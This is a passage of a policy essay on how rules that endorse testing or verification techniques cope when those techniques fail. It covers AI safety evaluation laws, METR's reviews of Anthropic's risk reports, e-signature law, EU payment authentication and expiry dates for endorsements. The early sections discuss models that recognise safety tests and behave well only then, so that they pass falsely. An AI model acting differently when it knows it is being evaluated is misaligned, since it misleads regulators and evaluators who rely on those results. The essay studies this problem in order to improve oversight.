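| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models | In force; code voluntary | Developer, within the state of the art |
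| California SB 53 | In force | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Developer |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Not law | New federal regulator |

No law in force creates a static reference to a failing test, so a developer can replace a saturated test at any time or keep using it. A Californian developer could satisfy the duty to publish by accurately reporting that a model behaved well on a test the model had recognised, although the result would mean little.

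A regulator could insist on better tests and apply them to every company, but its mistakes would also have greater effects. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator based its approval on a test that models had learned to recognise, a model that falsely passed would have official permission to be released. DEA's record with prescription software suggests that a regulator may be slow to replace its tests, especially if it writes them into a regulation instead of guidance. The next section compares rules that name a technique with rules that name a result.

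### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

All these arrangements need someone to judge whether the evidence from a developer's tests supports the conclusion. METR made such a judgement about Anthropic in October 2026. In August, Anthropic had published its *Risk Report* (2026), which rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The report's contents list includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment would probably have shown up in Anthropic's alignment assessment. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

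Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

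METR therefore accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. A rule that required only a verdict on whether the risk was low would leave out this useful distinction. METR's judgement also shows how much now depends on capability tests. If a model is safe because it is not yet capable enough to do great harm, its developer needs tests that can show the limits of its capabilities, and METR's hardest tasks had failed to do that for Mythos 5 in June. This reason for thinking models safe will stop holding as they improve, possibly before anyone can measure the change.

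METR had already raised the recognition problem in March, when its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on an earlier model was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment (METR, 2026). METR still agreed at the time that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

METR's power as a judge was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much better access for a second review in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed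 Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. However, the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outside readers could not see it.

In the emissions case, the West Virginia researchers could take a car onto the road and publish what they measured. An outside evaluator can test a released AI model in a similar way, but needs the developer's cooperation to study an unreleased one or to see how employees use it. The White House seems to want to strengthen outside checks, since Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor hired by the developer still has a reason to keep its client happy.

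### Fixed, changing and secret tests

The best argument for a fixed, public test is that everyone can compare the results. A regulator can see whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's, and companies know their rivals face the same questions. Outsiders can repeat the test and find mistakes in it. If each developer writes a new test for each model, a lower score for misbehaviour may only mean that the test was easier to pass.

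A fixed test can compare models unfairly if they differ in how well they recognise it. Suppose two models misbehave in 2% of real tasks, and one recognises 30% of the tests while the other recognises 80%. If both behave well whenever they recognise a test, the first will misbehave in 1.4% of tests and the second in 0.4%. The second looks safer only because it recognises more tests. For this reason, Li and colleagues recommend that developers report evaluation awareness alongside their safety results.

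Keeping tests secret reduces exposure, since a model cannot memorise answers that were never published. It does not prevent saturation, and it does little to prevent recognition because a secret scenario can look just as artificial as a public one. Secret tests are also harder to criticise, so a developer that fails one may reasonably ask whether the questions were sensible. If the evaluator has to run the test on the developer's computers, the developer may see the questions.

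| Problem | Harder tasks | Secret tasks | Tasks based on real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Help until models catch up | Do not help | Help if some are hard enough |
| Exposure | Help only if new | Help until they leak | Help if recent and unpublished |
| Recognition | Do not help | Help little | Help in part |

Tasks based on real use come closest to Europe's road test, but they are not easy to make. One method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced several messages. Those traces affected how real the conversation looked to other models, and such differences could change the models' ranking. Real conversations also contain private information, and waiting for a model to do something dangerous in real use is not an acceptable way to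 test for it.

Evaluators can change a test and still compare results from different years. Examination boards face the same problem every year and solve it by repeating some questions or giving two versions to the same group. An AI evaluator can run last year's model on this year's test. If the old model scores 35% on the new tasks and the new model scores 60%, the comparison is sound even though the tasks have never been used before. The evaluator needs continued access to old models, which a regulator could require developers to provide.

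Europe tests cars with a fixed laboratory test and a variable road test, and this combination seems right for AI as well. The fixed part would show trends, and the variable part, with some tasks kept secret and replaced often, would show whether those trends can be trusted. A model that did much better on the fixed part would give its evaluator a reason to investigate, as the gap between Volkswagens' laboratory and road results did. If a model recognises both parts equally well, the two scores will agree and both will be wrong. Evaluators would then need evidence that does not depend on the model being unaware of the test, such as records of its behaviour in real use or better ways to read its internal state.

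## Naming a technique or naming a result

A regulator that writes a particular test into a rule has to amend the rule when the test fails. It could instead state the result it wants and let companies decide how to achieve it. Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral if it favours no technique over another, and neutrality is the most obvious remedy for lock-in.

### One duty in three forms

Suppose a legislature wants banks to check who is calling before they discuss an account. It could word the duty in three ways.

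| Form of rule | Sample wording | Effect when cheap voice clones appear |
|---|---|---|
| Technique-based | "The bank shall compare the caller's voice with a stored sample." | The duty stays the same, and a bank that changes to another check breaks the rule |
| Result-based | "The bank shall let in no more than one impostor in 1,000." | A bank that relies on voice breaks the rule once too many clones pass |
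| State of the art | "The bank shall use checks that reflect the state of the art, taking account of cost." | The bank must change once better checks are available at a reasonable cost |

Many laws mix these forms. The EU, for example, requires marks on AI-generated content to be robust, but only as far as is technically feasible.

A company can comply with a rule that requires state-of-the-art verification even if the technique it uses has been defeated. If the best affordable check lets in a third of impostors, a bank that uses it meets the standard, though its customers are still exposed. Under the result-based version, no bank could comply while discussing accounts by telephone, so banks would have to stop doing so or the regulator would have to overlook the breach.

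### Does the duty update itself?

The argument for naming a result is that lawmakers cannot foresee which techniques adversaries will defeat, and that the result is still worth having after a technique fails. If both are true, a company with a duty to achieve the result must replace a failed technique without waiting for anyone to amend the law.

Officials' record supports the first premise. The FFIEC gave voice recognition as an example of a stronger control 18 months before a clone of a journalist's voice passed the voice check at Lloyds Bank.

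The second premise depends on how the rule defines the result. A bank can meet a result defined as a maximum false acceptance rate while most voice clones get through. Emissions law also set a result, but the authorities checked it with a test that Volkswagen's software could recognise. A result-based rule needs a technique for measuring the result, and adversaries can defeat that technique too.

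The regulator also has to specify the adversary in the rule. A limit of one impostor in 1,000 is easy to meet when impostors speak in their own voices and perhaps impossible to meet against an intelligence agency. The regulator could publish a list of attacks that testers must try. It would still need to update the list, perhaps every year, but a company could choose any defence that stopped the attacks.

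Even with a clear definition, a small firm may not know whether it complies. To be 95% confident that a check lets in no more than one impostor in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 independent impostor attempts that all fail. A small bank that gets 20 calls a year from impostors would need about 150 years without letting one in, and would have to know which callers were impostors. In practice it would buy a laboratory-tested product and trust the laboratory.

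Banks have asked for more guidance than a rule that specifies only a result. Schuster (2026), a lawyer who advises banks, told a congressional subcommittee in *Fighting Fraud on the Front Lines* that small banks often have limited analytical capacity and depend heavily on vendors. Schuster proposed that regulators study fraud periodically and keep an updated standard of "commercially reasonable" security. A bank that followed the standard in good faith would not be liable solely because a fraud had occurred. This would help banks that cannot measure their own results, but it would also give banks less reason to abandon a listed technique before regulators did. The standard's value would therefore depend on how quickly regulators updated it.

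### Utah's Digital Signature Act

Utah named a technique for signing contracts online in its Digital Signature Act, which the governor signed on 9 March 1995. The legislature rewrote much of the act a year later. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) describes how the scheme worked. A user generated a private key and a public key, then took the public key to a certification authority, a company that checked the user's identity and issued a certificate stating that the key belonged to that person. *Government Technology* compared the authority's role to a notary public's.

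The state issued licences to certification authorities that met conditions such as financial guarantees and annual audits. Licensing was voluntary, but the Act's legal presumptions in favour of a signature applied only if a licensed authority had issued the certificate. The Act therefore rewarded the technique without requiring it. It named public-key cryptography, not RSA or any other specific algorithm, and one of its stated purposes was to give legal effect to standards "such as X.509", a certificate format. If someone had broken RSA, signers could have changed algorithms without an amendment to the Act, which DEA's dated citations do not allow.

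Numerous states and several foreign countries followed Utah's lead, according to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*. But Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, judged that internet contracts relying on digital signature certificates were "trivially small in number, if not actually zero". Winn cites a trade report that VeriSign, a leading supplier, had installed more than 25,000 certificates on financial institutions' servers since 1998 but only about 345 for the people connecting to them.

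The mathematics was sound, but the Act addressed a problem that businesses had already solved in other ways. Its supporters expected strangers to meet online and rely on certificates to know whom they were dealing with. Winn explains that shops instead took card payments through the system that already served mail-order customers, and companies that traded regularly signed an agreement about how to identify each other. Server certificates became common because they secured the connection to a website without the customer having to do anything. Using certificates to sign contracts was much harder, because companies would have had to standardise their internal rules on who could sign for what, and nobody had found a profitable way to guarantee that a certificate was accurate.

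The way the Act assigned losses may also have put people off. Suppose a thief copied a customer's private key and signed an order for $50,000. The customer had a duty to take reasonable care of the key, and Biddle argues that the Act exposed users to potentially unlimited losses and gave them a difficult burden of proof. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so a well-informed shopper would have preferred the card.

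### The neutral laws that followed

In 2000 Utah adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law for the states, and Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). The Utah bill adopting UETA defines an electronic signature as any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it, so a typed name can qualify. Utah Legislature's *Legal recognition of electronic records, electronic signatures, and electronic contracts* (2000) also bars denying a signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. E-SIGN lets states adopt alternative procedures only if these neither require a specific technology nor give one greater legal status.

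Utah kept both systems for six years, although it soon reduced its own role in the older one. Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) made it optional for a state agency to act as a certification authority, which had previously been required. The governor signed the repeal of the Act in March 2006. National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two reasons: the Act conflicted with the neutral laws, and the technology had not caught on in the state. The lack of users seems more important, because Winn found almost no use in early 2001, when the neutral laws were only months old and the Act was almost six years old. In *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005), a post on his blog, Phil Windley, a former chief information officer of Utah, wrote that the repeal was "not a bad thing since it's not being used".

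Removing the Act still took some work. Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed 29 sections and amended 12 others, including provisions on non-profit corporations and on licences to handle controlled drugs. But few people had reason to object. The German banks that rely on video identification would lose much more from a repeal, so Utah's experience is weak evidence of how easily a legislature can withdraw a technique that people use.

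The Act also doesn't show what happens to a technique-based rule when its technique is defeated, because no adversary defeated this one. Utah's mistake was to endorse a sound technique for a purpose few people wanted it for. Biddle (1997), in *Legislating Market Winners*, concluded that legislatures should remove specific barriers to electronic commerce and otherwise let the market develop. Melling, in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act*, replied that a digital signature law need not pick a winner if it only sets default rules that people can replace by contract. Companies with an existing agreement could easily do that, but digital signature laws were supposed to help strangers, who had no contract.

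Technology-neutral laws are not strong evidence for result-based rules, because they don't require any particular level of security. They leave the parties to bear the risk of a weak signature. Winn points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes a signature to a person only if that person made it, and contains no presumptions that shift the burden of proof. If a customer denies signing a $50,000 order, the seller has to prove that the customer signed it. This is difficult if the seller relied on a defeated technique, so sellers have a reason to replace the technique even if no official has noticed the defeat.

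This arrangement avoids the need to measure security in advance, but it works only when a dispute reaches someone who can decide it, and works best when the company that chooses the check bears the loss. If a thief uses a false signature to obtain someone's medical records, the victim may never find out.

### Categories of proof in EU payment law

EU payment law specifies the types of evidence but not the techniques. The second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments. The customer must supply at least two of the three types of evidence that NIST also uses: knowledge, possession and inherence (something the customer is). The elements must be independent, so that compromising one does not weaken the other.

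The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank regulators, said which techniques qualified in an opinion of June 2019.

| Category | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Password, PIN, answers to challenge questions | User name, details printed on a card |
| Possession | A device, shown by a one-time code sent to it | A card, shown by the details printed on it |
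| Inherence | Fingerprint, face, voice, typing rhythm | A memorised swiping pattern, which is knowledge |

A bank can replace texted codes with a security key without a change in the law, since both prove possession. The EBA could remove voice from its list by publishing another opinion, but removing biometrics altogether would require new legislation. However, the list includes voice recognition and challenge questions, so the legal categories alone do not exclude techniques that AI or data theft has weakened.

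The categories may soon offer less protection. In April 2026 the member states' ambassadors approved a new Payment Services Regulation, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The law firm Dudkowiak expects it to apply in 2028. According to Binar's summary, the final text allows both elements to be biometric. If so, a customer could pay with a face and a voice, and the same advance in AI might defeat both. Suppose a criminal's fakes pass each check 40% of the time. If the results were independent, the fakes would pass both checks 16% of the time. If the same victims were easy to fake in both ways, the figure could approach 40%. The independence requirement would then matter much more than the number of elements.

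The current rules are also partly based on results. A payment company may skip strong authentication for a payment that looks low-risk if its overall fraud rate is low enough. For online card payments, the limit is 0.13% of the value of payments for transactions up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. Suppose a company handles €200 million of these payments in a quarter and €100,000 of them are fraudulent. Its rate is 0.05%, so it can use the exemption up to €250. If fraud rises to €160,000, the rate is 0.08%. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, the company must go back to strong authentication for payments between €100 and €250.

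This part of the rule does update itself. If criminals learn to fool the company's risk software, the fraud rate rises and the company loses the exemption, even if nobody knows how they did it. This works because payments are numerous, losses are measured in euros and most victims eventually complain. Few other checks in this field have all three advantages.

When a rule names a result instead of a technique, the choice of result still matters. Schuster describes frauds in which criminals deceive customers into sending the money themselves. The customer passes every authentication check, so a rule based only on how often the wrong person logs in would count these cases as successes, while one based on the amount of money stolen would count the losses.

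### How named techniques return

Companies that face a technology-neutral law want to know what will satisfy the authorities, and officials usually tell them, as the EBA did with its list. In its adequacy finding for the Code on marking AI-generated content, the European Commission similarly favours two techniques that the law does not name.

E-SIGN bars federal and state agencies that interpret its main provisions from favouring a specific technology for electronic records and signatures. However, they may favour one in performance standards for stored records if the standards serve an important governmental objective and are substantially related to it. The ban does not cover government purchasing, so a state can require one technique from all its suppliers. Other laws can also name techniques for particular purposes. Florida, for example, adopted UETA in 2000 but still wrote credit-file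 questions into its 2019 law on online notarization.

Naming techniques in guidance is usually better than naming them in legislation, because officials can change guidance faster. But they can also change it without consulting anyone. Schuster complains that US regulators have used FAQs in ways that some banks thought extended their liability beyond the law, and that small banks give in because they cannot afford to argue. A bank in that position will treat a suggested technique as compulsory. Officials can reduce this risk by stating that the techniques they name are only examples and by accepting evidence that another technique works at least as well.

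Utah briefly had a rule of this kind for notaries, who normally require a signer to appear in person. The National Notary Association notes that the law had accepted electronic communications and proof of identity that were as reliable as face-to-face ones. The 2006 bill that repealed the technology-specific Digital Signature Act also removed those provisions. This narrowed notaries' options for verifying a stranger to a government identity document or a credible witness.

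### Declining to endorse anything

An authority can refuse to endorse any technique when none is good enough. Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), took roughly this position on software supposed to recognise AI-written essays. Its 2025 guidance, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, warned universities that they could not reliably detect AI use in unsupervised work and advised them to redesign their assessments. A university might, for instance, supervise tasks at important points in a degree and let students use AI elsewhere.

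Australian law already sets a required result for university assessments. They must be able to confirm that students have learned what the course was meant to teach. An essay written at home with AI may not confirm this, whether or not a detector flags it. TEQSA, the regulator, could therefore reject a technique without weakening the duty.

Detectors of this kind look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing, so they need no watermark. The early ones were poor. OpenAI reported that its own detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it in July 2023. That year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written.

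Newer detectors can be much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared four in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Only one, Pangram, could catch nearly all the AI text while wrongly flagging no more than one in 200 human-written passages. The refusal to endorse detectors may therefore go out of date, just as an endorsement can.

A low error rate still leaves a problem for universities. If students submit 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI, and a detector wrongly flags one honest essay in 200, it will flag about 45 honest essays.

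| | Detector catches 95% of AI essays | Detector catches 30% after students disguise them |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 950 | 300 |
| Honest essays flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Share of flagged essays that are honest | 4.5% | 13% |

As more cheats learn to evade an AI detector, a larger share of the students it flags are innocent, even though it still flags innocent students at the same rate. A university would struggle to notice this because it cannot count the AI essays the detector missed. A bank can often confirm a suspected fraud by asking the customer, but a student accused of using AI may have no way to prove they didn't. Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. According to ABC News, the university had dismissed about a quarter of its misconduct referrals after investigation, including every case in which the detector's result was the only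 evidence.

Under TEQSA's advice, a university can still use a detector, for example to decide which students to interview about their work, but it cannot point to the regulator's approval when it accuses a student or vouches for a degree. Following the advice is also a burden, because supervised assessment takes staff time and is harder to arrange for students who live far from a campus. TEQSA could give this advice because universities had another way to check what students knew. By contrast, an authority that refused to endorse any remote identity check would shut out people who could not get to an office.

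## Expiry dates

An authority that has to endorse a technique can set an expiry date, which lawyers call a sunset clause. The endorsement then ends on that date unless someone acts to renew it. This shifts the burden of persuading the authority from people who want to withdraw the endorsement to people who want to keep it.

DEA left its false match limit for electronic prescriptions, which has no end date, unchanged for years. Its temporary permissions for prescribing by video had an end date. DEA extended them several times, but it finished the permanent rules shortly before the permissions were due to expire again.

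### Four things that can expire

| What expires | Example | What remains in force |
|---|---|---|
| A whole law or regulation | A Tennessee administrative rule, which lapses within a year unless the legislature renews it | Nothing |
| One endorsement | NIST's approval of SHA-1, which ends in 2030 | The duty to protect data, and approval of other algorithms |
| A product's certificate | Validation of an encryption library for five years | Approval of the algorithms in the library |
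| An issued credential | A website's certificate, valid for at most 200 days | The product, the algorithm and the rule |

To remove a defeated technique, an authority has to stop endorsing it. If the whole law expired, a bank might no longer have to check callers at all. Expiry dates on product certificates do little, because a company can renew the certificate of a voice-comparison product for as long as the underlying standard approves voice comparison. When a credential expires, a thief can no longer use a stolen key, but the replacement normally relies on the same algorithm.

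NIST has been stricter with some algorithms than with others when ending their approval. At the end of 2017 it stopped approving some older methods of encrypting one key with another, and announced that products using them would be removed from its active list. After 4 February 2024 it refused new products that made signatures with DSA, an old signature algorithm, but left existing certificates alone. Current users could therefore keep relying on DSA until their certificates expired for some other reason.

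### NIST's five-year certificates

The best working example of expiry is NIST's validation programme for cryptographic modules, the software libraries and devices that encrypt and sign data for a product. Independent laboratories test each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, agencies should regard unvalidated modules as "providing no protection" and treat data encrypted with them as unencrypted.

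A certificate normally stays on the active list for five years. For example, NIST lists 12 November 2031 as the end date for the module used by the Go programming language. The five-year policy began in February 2017. NIST's *2016-2014 Notices* shows that makers of older modules had over a year's warning and could keep them on the list if a laboratory confirmed that they still complied.

NIST can also retire a standard before the certificates issued under it reach their own end dates. FIPS 140-3 took effect in 2019, replacing FIPS 140-2, the 2001 security standard for modules. By 2020 NIST had announced that certificates under the old standard would leave the active list in September 2026. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, makers that already had a contract with a laboratory could apply for about six more months, until April 2022, to submit new modules under the old standard.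 The certificates still moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, within a day of the date NIST had given six years earlier (Ivezic 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

| Status of the module | In a new system | In an existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Allowed | Allowed |
| Historical | Agencies should not use it | Agencies may keep it, and buy more, if they accept the risk |
| Revoked | Not allowed | Not allowed |

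NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that a historical certificate is either more than five years old or inconsistent with a change in the programme, and that NIST has not revoked it. Historical status therefore stops new reliance on the old standard without ending existing reliance. An agency can keep an old database running on a FIPS 140-2 module, but should not build a new one on it. Historical status also does not change other agencies' rules, and DEA's regulation on electronic prescriptions still cites FIPS 140-2.

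Expiry dates put pressure on whoever has to approve the replacements. NIST already had a significant backlog of modules in 2020, and Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that its reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. In June 2024 NIST began to offer interim certificates, which lasted only two years, to modules that had passed their laboratory tests and a lighter NIST review. If the maker then passed a fuller review, NIST extended the certificate to the full five years. This is a sensible use of expiry, because approvals based on less evidence ended sooner.

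The queue has shortened recently. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) counted 244 modules in process on 24 July, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) listed 181 on 30 November. Some modules still wait a long time. One storage drive on the November list had been pending review since August 2025.

NIST kept to its date under favourable conditions. Everyone had six years' notice, the new standard made few major technical changes, buyers with old systems could keep using them, and nobody had defeated the old standard. The transition is good evidence that an authority can keep to an end date, but weaker evidence about whether a date would remove a technique that fraudsters had learned to beat.

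### What happens to laws with end dates

Most research on expiry concerns legislatures. There is little of it, as Bar-Siman-Tov (2018) complained in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*. It gives no reliable estimate of how often temporary laws lapse or improve.

Expiry dates in the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act led Congress to review 16 surveillance provisions, but most of them survived. The provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then in March 2006 made 14 permanent with some new safeguards and gave the other two a later expiry date. One of those two, on access to business records, lapsed in March 2020 after several more renewals.

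US states have tried expiry on a larger scale. In Texas, most state agencies close on a set date, generally after 12 years, unless the legislature passes a law to continue them. In the review before that date, the agency evaluates itself, a commission's staff independently analyse its performance and costs, and the commission holds public hearings, according to Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). Baugus and Bose found in *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015) that states usually set intervals of four to 12 years.

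Thirty-six states passed broad sunset laws, beginning in 1976, but by 1992 only 22 still used them. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* notes that in 1992 one state dropped its rule that agencies expire automatically every six years. This put the burden back on people who want change, because the legislature now has to pass a bill to close an agency.

Two think tanks have summarised recent statistical work by the economist Quandt and colleagues on whether sunset laws help state economies. Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports a lasting gain after one state's 1991 law, but statistically inconclusive results for New Hampshire and Utah. The researchers suspect that a sunset law produces a single round of "cleaning house" rather than faster growth every year. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that expiry works best when people believe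 the threat and legislators must actively choose renewal, and that otherwise the dates become "symbolic deadlines".

Economic performance is a very indirect measure of whether officials removed rules that had stopped working, and states that adopt strict sunset laws may differ from others in many ways. The point about credible threats is more useful here, and it fits NIST's experience. Legislators deciding whether to keep a state agency also consider jobs, services and politics, whereas a laboratory can test whether a face check still stops impostors. Officials could therefore examine a technique more rigorously than legislators examine an agency, if someone pays for the tests.

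### The case for an end date

Adversaries often defeat endorsed techniques, and nobody can predict when, so an endorsement should not be permanent. But a date chosen in advance will rarely coincide with the defeat. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library that let attackers read private keys from a server's memory. An end date several years away would not have helped. NIST had to tell users to contact their suppliers and tell suppliers to get corrected versions validated.

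Certificates can make a defeat before the expiry date worse. NIST explains that if a maker patches a validated module, the old version stays validated but the patched one is not, because no laboratory has tested the new code. NIST strongly recommends patching anyway, but an agency concerned only with using validated modules would keep the vulnerable version until its certificate expired. An expiry date therefore has to come with a power to withdraw approval sooner.

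Officials often do nothing when no one has a duty to act, as happened with credit-file questions. With an expiry date, an endorsement ends unless they renew it. They may still renew it without much thought, since the IRS has kept the questions even though it revises Publication 1345 every year.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an endorsement lasts $T$ years at a time, a defeat is equally likely at any point in the term, and the authority never withdraws approval early. If each renewal decision has a chance $q$ of catching a defeat that has already happened, the average exposure period is

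$$\frac{T}{2} + T \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

The first part is the average wait until the next renewal date. The second is the time added by renewals that miss the defeat.

| Chance that a renewal catches the defeat | Five-year term | Two-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 3 years |
| 20% | 22.5 years | 9 years |

A shorter term helps a great deal if officials remain just as careful. But if cutting the term from five years to two overloads them, and their chance of catching a defeat falls from 50% to 20%, the average exposure rises from 7.5 years to nine. An authority with a small staff may do better with a longer term and proper tests.

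Expiry also puts the burden of persuasion on people with the means to meet it. The German banks that lobbied to keep video identification, for example, can afford to commission tests of it. They would prefer tests that their systems pass, so the authority should choose the laboratory and the attacks. The authority also needs to be careful when it first approves a technique. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) distinguishes the use of temporary laws as a regulatory tool from their political uses, and one obvious political use is to win over doubters. Officials may likewise approve a weak technique because they expect to review it in three years.

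Companies that invest in a technique will worry about losing approval. If an identity check costs $600,000 to build and certify, a company with a three-year endorsement has to recover $200,000 a year unless it is willing to bet on renewal. With a six-year endorsement, it would need to recover only $100,000 a year. Short terms therefore favour large suppliers. But a known expiry date is easier to plan around than a rule that officials might change at any time, and an authority can reduce the uncertainty by announcing its renewal decision well before that date.

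Finally, the argument assumes that people will have something acceptable to use once the endorsement ends, which is the hardest part to guarantee. If NIST had revoked every FIPS 140-2 certificate in September 2026, agencies would have had to treat much working encryption as no encryption. The historical list avoided this, but a similar list would be a poor answer for a technique that fraudsters could already beat, because it would let them continue the fraud.

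The move to post-quantum algorithms shows how far replacements can lag. Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that OpenSSL released a version supporting ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025, and that it was validated about 19 months later. Of 854 FIPS 140-3 records Hurst examined in December 2026, only 23 covered either algorithm, and 14 covered ML-DSA, the signature algorithm. An agency that bought a finished product must also wait for the manufacturer to build in the validated library and test it. Hurst warns that such buyers can be "stuck with a deadline and no way to meet it".

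The deadlines are also moving. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach to replacing the older algorithms. About six weeks later, NIST said it would bring the retirement dates forward.

### A sample clause

A rule on remote identity checks could end its endorsement of one technique and keep the underlying duty in force. It might read:

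> 1. A provider shall verify the identity of each new customer by means that resist impersonation with commonly available tools. This duty has no end date.
> 2. Until 31 December 2029, the Authority shall presume that a provider meets this duty if it uses a face check that has passed the tests in the Annex.
> 3. The Authority may renew the presumption for up to three years at a time, but only if it publishes, at least 12 months before the end date, independent test results that cover attacks discovered since its last decision.
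> 4. If the Authority finds that fraudsters can defeat the face check, it shall end the presumption within 30 days and may require providers to check recent customers again.
> 5. If too few replacements are available when the presumption ends, the Authority may extend it once, for up to 12 months, for providers that add a second check that does not depend on the customer's face or voice.

The clause names a technique only in the presumption, so a provider may use something else at any time if it can show that the alternative works. Fingerprints, documents and security keys could each have a separate presumption with a different expiry date.

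A rule on watermarks could follow the same plan with one change. The presumption would end for newly generated content, but providers would have to keep detecting the old marks and include a warning if people had learned to forge them.

Suppose that in March 2028 someone starts selling software that injects convincing fake video into the face check, and impostors use it to open 500 accounts a month. If only the end date stops them, they will open 11,000 accounts over the remaining 22 months. If the Authority takes three months to establish that the check has been defeated and another month to end the presumption, the impostors will open about 2,000, and the Authority can order providers to check those customers again. Providers also have to switch techniques, but ending the presumption gives them a legal reason to do so quickly.

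If the Authority overlooks the software, its next renewal tests should reveal it before the end of 2028. The clause works much less well if the software appears in February 2029, because the Authority may already have renewed the presumption until the end of 2032. The clause would then rely on paragraph 4 for almost four years. Moving the renewal decision closer to the end date would make the tests more current but give companies less notice. It therefore matters a great deal who has the duty to declare a defeat and on what evidence.

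Suppose the face check fails its renewal tests and the replacement is late. A company releases a better check in January 2029, and certification takes 19 months, as it did for OpenSSL. The new check is ready in August 2030, about seven months after the presumption ended. Paragraph 5 covers the gap, and customers have some protection in the meantime because an impostor must also pass a second check, which a fake face does not help with.

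If certification took 30 months instead, the extension would run out at the end of 2030 and leave a six-month gap. Providers would still have to verify customers, and could do so in person or by posting a code to the customer's address. A large bank could probably manage this, but a small online lender with no branches might have to stop taking new customers, and some people who live far from an office would lose access for a while. The Authority could not extend the presumption again without going back to the legislature. That makes the deadline more believable, but it also means planning for a replacement has to begin well before 2029.

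## Review, and who may declare a technique defeated

The sample clause on face checks gives an authority 30 days to end an endorsement once it finds that fraudsters can defeat the technique. The clause does not require anyone to look for a defeat before the next renewal, or specify how much evidence the authority needs to find one. A rule can fill these gaps by providing for reviews, in which the authority reconsiders whether a technique still works. Unlike an expiry date, a review leaves the endorsement in place unless the authority decides to change it.

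### Scheduled, triggered and continuous review

A scheduled review takes place on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has reported a problem, so officials have to examine even techniques that everyone assumes are fine. But if a technique fails the day after a review, nobody has to examine it again until the next one.

A review trigger is an event, such as a published attack or a jump in fraud losses, that requires the authority to reconsider an endorsement early. It can shorten the wait for a review to days, but only if someone notices the defeat and reports it, and thieves who have learned to beat a voice check have good reason to keep it secret.

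Continuous adversarial testing means paying people to keep trying to defeat a technique. Their results do not change a rule, but can supply the evidence for a trigger. If testers try once a month and have a 30% chance each time of discovering a defeat that has already happened, they will discover it in just under three months on average. A review every two years would take a year on average, even if it never missed anything. This comparison assumes that the monthly tests are independent, which is optimistic, because testers who have never thought of injecting a false video will miss that attack every month.

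The EU's Code on marking AI-generated content has scheduled reviews, and the European Commission says the AI Office may also arrange updates in response to technological developments. The Office may therefore act early if someone defeats a watermark, but no event obliges it to. Companies that sign the Code must keep testing their marks, but the Commission's text only encourages them to update their threat assessments frequently, so a company could go on testing against old attacks. Companies may also invite independent experts to attack their marks, as the law firm PLMJ notes, but they do not have to.

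### How often authorities look

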